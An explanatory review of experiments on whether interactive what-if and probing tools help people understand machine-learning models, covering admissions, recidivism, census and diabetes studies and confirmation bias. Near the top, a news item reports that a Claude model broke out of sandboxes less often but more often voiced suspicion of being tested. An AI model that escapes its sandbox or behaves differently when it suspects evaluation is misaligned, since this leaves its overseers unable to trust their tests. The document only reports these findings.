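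Other tools from 2026 help people compare or read runs. *InconLens* (2026) lines up several runs of the same team of agents so that developers can find where the runs diverge. Transluce's *Docent Agent* answers questions about a collection of runs, such as why a new version scores worse, and cites the runs behind each claim. *Transect* (Pilditch and Voudouris, 2026) arranges a long run on a timeline with labels written by a language model. Pilditch and Voudouris demonstrated it on an evaluation that produced almost 13 million tokens. They warn that such assistants leave evaluators with many choices, so two people could analyse the same run and reach different conclusions. *Transect* lets users check each interpretation against the original text.

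According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Anthropic found that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

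## Do people who probe a model understand it better?

Experiments have produced conflicting results. In one, people who could edit the inputs of an admissions model predicted its decisions better than people who could only look at examples. In two others, editing tools had no clear benefit. The developers' studies of NLIZE and the What-If Tool can't resolve the conflict because they had no comparison group. Researchers have also measured understanding in several ways, and a person can do well on one measure and badly on another.

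### Measures of understanding

The most direct test of whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict what it will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered input. For example, the toy classifier in the first section gives patient D a score of 0.98, and the person might have to predict whether it would still classify D as diabetic with a glucose value of 90. Users of a probing tool ask the same kind of question, but they can run the model to get the answer.

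People can pass a test of predicting a model's answers without learning anything about the model. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who always gives the correct answer will predict the model's answer 90% of the time but miss every one of its mistakes. Some researchers now use language models in place of people in these tests, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can also bypass the explanations.

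In other experiments, researchers plant a fault and count how many people find it. This task is closer to a data scientist's job, but a plain chart of the data may reveal the fault to someone who doesn't understand the model. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to pick the best image classifier. The images they used were selected so that only people who understood the explanations could choose correctly.

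Researchers can also test whether people make better decisions with a model's help, but people can do that by copying a good model without understanding it. Even someone who can predict a model perfectly may not know when it is wrong, because that takes knowledge of the subject.

Many studies simply ask people how well they understand the model. This is easy to do, but in several of the experiments below, people's ratings of their own understanding didn't match their results.

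### An admissions model that people could edit

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, recruited 202 online workers and analysed the responses of the 199 who passed an attention check. About 70% of these knew little or nothing about algorithms. The participants had to work out how a program judged applicants for a master's degree. The program multiplied each of 15 attributes by a weight, added up the results and used the total to place the applicant in one of four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

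Four groups each used a different interface. The static versions showed fixed profiles, and the interactive ones let people change any attribute and see the new decision. Half of the interfaces were black-box, and the other half added a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of two improved test scores would help an applicant more. For some questions, the researchers hid the attributes' names. Most people would guess that higher grades help an applicant even if they had learned nothing about the program, but they can't guess the effect of "Unnamed Attribute 1".

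These averages follow from the published regression results.

| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding out of 7 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static, with contributions | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with contributions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

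The interactive groups got 1.5 to 1.8 more questions right than the matching static groups. Cheng and colleagues report a gain of about two, but they seem to have counted the control group among the static ones. Either figure is a substantial improvement. The black-box editing group also did better than the group shown a static display of contributions, so trying changes helped these participants more than seeing part of the calculation.

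But people in the interactive groups also spent over four minutes longer, and a static group that spent as long might have done as well. The paper describes this as time spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If the interface stayed open during the quiz, some participants may have looked up answers by entering the values, which requires less understanding than predicting the answers.

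The model was also unusually easy to learn by probing. Because it was linear, users could apply what they learned from editing one applicant to the others, which they often cannot do with a neural network.

The chart of contributions raised people's scores but not their ratings of their own understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart showed people how complex the program was, which led them to underestimate how well they understood it. None of the interfaces affected trust. Some participants disliked the idea of a machine deciding on admissions, however well they understood the program.

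### Editing a defendant's record

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports a much larger experiment on decision-making, with 1,296 online workers for each of three tasks. In the first task, people predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of release before trial. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

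Participants practised on a few examples and then judged 20 new cases. Some had help from a linear classifier. The static interface showed the classifier's prediction and highlighted the features or words behind it. In the interactive interface, people could also change a defendant's age, record or other features, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

Interactive explanations did not lead to significantly better decisions than static ones in any task. They also didn't reduce over-trust, which here means agreeing with the model when it is wrong. Participants who used the interactive version only during practice and then worked alone did no better than those who had practised with the static version.

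This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' result. Participants who had the model's help could see its answer, so they needed to know when to overrule it, rather than how to predict it. On ordinary cases in the pretrial task, the model was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 60.9% for people working alone, so a participant could gain about 7.5 percentage points by copying it. To do better than that, they had to recognise the model's mistakes. Editing a defendant's age shows how the model would respond, but not what the defendant will do.

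People in both defendant tasks were still more likely to find the help useful when it was interactive. In an earlier pilot with 15 students, some hardly touched the controls and others played with them at length. One student commented, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

Liu, Lai and Tan also asked which features had most influenced people's decisions about defendants. Those who had used the interactive version more often named age and type of offence in the pretrial task, and race and sex in the reoffending task. The researchers worry that interactive explanations may reinforce biases. But people may have learned something accurate about the data, which would explain part of this result. Race was among the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in that dataset. Either way, the result is a reason for caution, because letting people switch a defendant's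 race draws their attention to race.

### When a program chooses the edit

Participants in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) read explanations but made no edits. However, the experiment measured their predictions of the model's answers unusually carefully. It included equal numbers of cases that the model had got right and wrong, so someone who always predicted that the model was right would score only 50%. It also measured everyone's accuracy before they saw any explanations.

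Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation, including one that showed the most similar example the model had learned from (the "prototype"). The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers about two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from census data whether a person had a high income.

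Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, grouping the same answers first by dataset and then by type of test. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, with a 95% interval of 2 to 20 points. Prototypes raised accuracy on altered inputs by almost 10 points, with an interval of 1 to 18. The other gains and losses were too uncertain to interpret. At the usual 5% threshold, about one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance, so even the LIME and prototype results need confirmation.

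The explanation closest to a what-if tool showed a short series of edits that changed the model's answer, with the model's scores after each edit. An algorithm chose the edits. People's accuracy rose by 5 points on the census data and fell by 2 on the reviews, and neither change was clearly different from zero.

One review shows why seeing an edit may not help people predict the network's next answer. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its answer after "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". Only 7 of 13 correctly predicted "negative". The algorithm's edit had also made the review negative, but its changes included replacing "bittersweet" with "sappy", so it showed participants the network's answer to a different sentence from the one they had to judge.

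People's ratings did not predict which explanations worked. Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points for the reviews. A combination of several explanations got some of the highest ratings but produced no clear gain.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) suggests a way to make such edits more informative. Its experiment compared two kinds of counterfactual on tabular data. A point counterfactual gives one alternative, such as "with a glucose value of 100, the model would have classified patient D as healthy". An interval counterfactual gives a range, which shows the user where the answer changes. For example, the toy classifier classifies D as healthy at any glucose value up to 110.

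Intervals produced a statistically significant improvement in people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation, while points did not. This doesn't by itself prove that intervals are better than points, because the effect of points could be real but slightly smaller. The paper also cites three earlier studies that could not confirm an objective benefit from point counterfactuals, although people consistently report that they help them understand.

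These results matter for the What-If Tool, whose nearest counterfactual is a single point. Its users can also find a range by trying several values, but the experiment tested ranges that a program had already worked out. The experiment doesn't show what will work for other kinds of models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* cites a 2025 study of text-generating models, in which explanations helped people predict the models' behaviour more on tasks that required a skill than on tasks that required knowledge.

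### Faults that practitioners missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model trained on altered census records. The data scientists also received charts, made with one of two popular programs, that showed how the model used each feature. They were asked questions that touched on six common problems.

| Problem | Data scientists who identified it |
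|---|---|
| For a tenth of the high earners, the average age of 38 had replaced their real age | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names stood for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Two features both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The model used data from 1994 and might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| The model needed improvements, which people had to suggest from 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

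The false ages created a spike in predicted income at 38, much like the dip in Prospector's glucose chart. Most participants had a chart showing the spike while they answered a question about age, but still didn't identify the cause. Showing a problem on a chart is therefore not enough if the user doesn't question it.

A survey of 197 data scientists, along with the observed sessions, showed widespread over-trust. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious. Some did so even after seeing explanations that the researchers had deliberately made nonsensical, though more experienced people were less likely to. Everyone in the observed group had the charts, so the counts in the table don't show whether the charts helped or hurt.

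Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They divided 119 machine learning practitioners among five conditions: a notebook with ordinary code, two programs that produce static charts, and two interactive tools, Google's What-If Tool and Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard. They registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

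People with static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as people with only the notebook, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. The researchers argue that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and that a chart gives them one quickly.

In their example, a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived the Titanic. Someone asked to name a change that would reverse this prediction might suggest an age of 70, because the chart shows lower survival for older people. But the model would still predict that this passenger survived, since travelling first class offsets the effect of age.

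A what-if tool suits this question because the user can enter an age of 70 and see the result. For reasons like this, the researchers expected interactive tools to encourage more careful thinking. But people using them also settled for inaccurate answers, and they reported more mental effort and found the tools harder to use.

This is the most direct experimental evidence on the What-If Tool, and it is unfavourable. However, with about 24 people per condition, the study could easily miss a modest benefit. Participants also worked on a task the researchers had set, whereas the tool's reported successes came from people investigating their own models, who had more background knowledge and more reason to persist.

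In a further analysis, people who answered more accurately tended to be less confident, more sceptical and less satisfied with their tool's usability. A developer who chose between designs by asking users how confident they felt could therefore end up with the worse one, though these associations don't show that doubt improves accuracy.

### Success without a comparison group

Two other studies reported high success rates but didn't compare their tools with anything else. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, tested a Microsoft tool on 12 of the company's data scientists. The tool works with generalised additive models, which have the form

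y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … .

Here y is the prediction, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve for one feature x. In a linear model, each curve would be a straight line. The constant and the curves are the whole model, so a user can add up their values to get any prediction. This makes the curves more complete than Prospector's partial dependence plots, which average over differences between people. When the user points to another value on a curve, Gamut shows the prediction that would result.

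Each participant explored two models in a 90-minute session and answered all the prepared questions, about ten per model. Most participants often tried "what if" changes, both to answer questions and to check how sensitive the model was to a feature. When asked about interaction, they said they couldn't imagine answering the questions without it. But people usually studied such models using printed charts of the same curves, and the study had no comparison group using those printouts to measure how much the interaction added.

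*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard on which health workers and patients could change values such as blood sugar and see the predicted risk. The researchers first asked 11 health workers whether a mock-up could show what would happen if a patient's blood sugar fell from 7.5 to below 6. It could, but six failed to answer because the control was hard to find. The team then added icons to mark the parts that users could change.

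Next, 45 health workers and 51 patients with diabetes used a working version. The researchers checked people's reasons as well as their answers, and counted a justification as sufficient only if it included all the right reasons and no unnecessary ones.

| Task | Group | Correct answer | Correct answer with sufficient justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest how to lower a patient's risk | Health workers | 100% | 69% |
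| | Patients | 88% | 45% |
| Explain why a patient's predicted risk was high or low | Health workers | 96% | 91% |
| | Patients | 88% | 67% |

The gap was widest for the suggestions, where nearly half of the patients gave correct advice but couldn't fully justify it from the display. Nurses and diabetes patients already know that exercise and a better diet help people at risk, so they can give correct advice without having learned anything about the model. In the interviews about the mock-up, most health workers drew on such knowledge. Unnamed attributes, like those Cheng and colleagues used, would have separated what participants learned about the model from what they already knew.

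The dashboard also included recommendations, lists of risk factors and comparisons with other patients, and people often combined them, so the high scores can't show how much the editing contributed. Patients said that seeing the risk change made them more motivated to use the dashboard, which may be valuable in itself but isn't the same as understanding.

### Why the results differ

Here are the five controlled experiments side by side.

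| Experiment | What people had to do | Who chose the changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Predict a linear model | The user | Editing beat static displays |
| Liu, Lai and Tan | Decide about a person | The user | Editing was no better than static displays |
| Hase and Bansal | Predict a neural network | A program | Few clear gains from explanations |
| Kaur, Conrad and colleagues | Answer questions about data and a model | The user, in two of five conditions | Editing did not prevent inaccurate answers |
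| *Improving understanding and trust in AI* | Show understanding of a model | A program | Ranges beat no explanation, single points did not clearly do so |

The task probably explains much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues asked people which change would help an applicant more, and people can see that directly by editing the inputs. A decision about a defendant depends mostly on things that editing doesn't show. Hutter and Pradel's small test of a debugger for AI agents weakly supports this explanation, because the debugger helped people find a bug but hardly improved their answers to general questions about an agent's run.

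Expertise is a less convincing explanation. The beginners in the admissions experiment gained from editing and the professionals in the 2024 experiment didn't, but their control groups were also very different. The beginners' control group had only a list of attributes, while the professionals' had the data, the model and the skill to write their own tests, so a tool had much less to add. In the admissions experiment, people with a degree scored higher overall, but there was no sign that they gained more or less from editing than others did.

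Time matters too, but more of it doesn't always help. Extra time went with better answers in the admissions experiment, and the static charts in the 2024 experiment seem to have done harm by leading people to stop early. But Liu, Lai and Tan's interactive groups took 12 minutes instead of 7 and made no better decisions. They may have spent the extra time learning facts about the model that were of little use for the task.

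None of these experiments isolates the effect of choosing one's own edits, because people who edit also see different cases, and often more of them, than people with a static display. A cleaner test would show a second group recordings of the first group's edits, so that both groups saw the same inputs and outputs but only one chose the edits. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* cites a finding that people who invent their own counterfactuals for images make broader, more typical ones than algorithms do. Choosing might therefore help, since broad changes may teach more than the smallest possible one, but it also lets people avoid the cases that would prove them wrong.

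### Looking for confirming cases

People often test a guess only with examples they expect to fit it. Psychologists have studied this habit since 1960 with Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. Participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they propose other triples to find out what it is. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Each triple fits, so they become sure of their guess. The actual rule is "any increasing numbers". They could have found their mistake by trying 1, 2, 3, which fits the rule but not their guess.

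The same thing can happen with the toy diabetes classifier. Suppose a user thinks it classifies people as diabetic if their glucose value is above 120 and healthy otherwise. They try values of 150 and 90 for several 50-year-olds and get scores of 0.95 and 0.05, as expected. More tests at that age will never contradict the user's guess. But a 70-year-old with a value of 115 scores 0.62 and counts as diabetic, so the guess is wrong.

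Testing a case that should fit a guess can still show that the guess is wrong. The user's guess also implies that a 30-year-old with a value of 125 is diabetic, but the score is only 0.38. This test refuted the guess because the patient was very different from the earlier ones. Users therefore need to vary their tests as well as look for counterexamples.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026), which studies confirmation bias in language models, distinguishes between choosing evidence one-sidedly and interpreting it one-sidedly. The clearest observations from a probing tool concern interpretation. Hohman and colleagues had Gamut's users write down their expectations before seeing a model. The users then took the model as confirmation of their beliefs and eagerly looked for reasons behind its explanations without first asking whether those explanations were correct. But some of those beliefs were presumably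 true, and the researchers did not report how many of the users' edits could have contradicted them. The study therefore hints at how people choose their probes but doesn't measure the bias.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested the effect of one-sided evidence, although its participants were using a chatbot to look for a hidden rule instead of probing a classifier. Some used a chatbot instructed to provide confirming examples, and others used an ordinary one. Both chatbots made people less likely to discover the rule and more confident in their wrong guesses, and the results for the two were indistinguishable. People who received random examples did better, because some of the examples fitted the true rule but not their guess.

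This suggests adding randomly chosen cases to a probing tool, alongside the ones the user picks. The user of the diabetes classifier would then soon see patients of other ages. None of these studies tested that design with a trained model, and random cases will rarely expose a fault that affects one person in a thousand.

*The Keyhole Effect* (2026), which criticises the use of chat interfaces for data analysis, proposes showing competing hypotheses together to make it easy to look for contrary evidence. For the diabetes classifier, a tool could list "glucose above 120" next to "glucose and age combined" and suggest a patient for whom the two give different answers. The idea is sensible, but the paper doesn't test it.

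CheckList provides the best evidence for a change that works in practice. Its plain list of abilities to test more than doubled the number of bugs people found. The experiment didn't measure bias, but a list does push people towards cases they wouldn't have thought of. Such aids may become more important as more people probe models through chatbots, because a user who asks an ordinary chatbot for examples that illustrate a suspicion may get only examples that support it.
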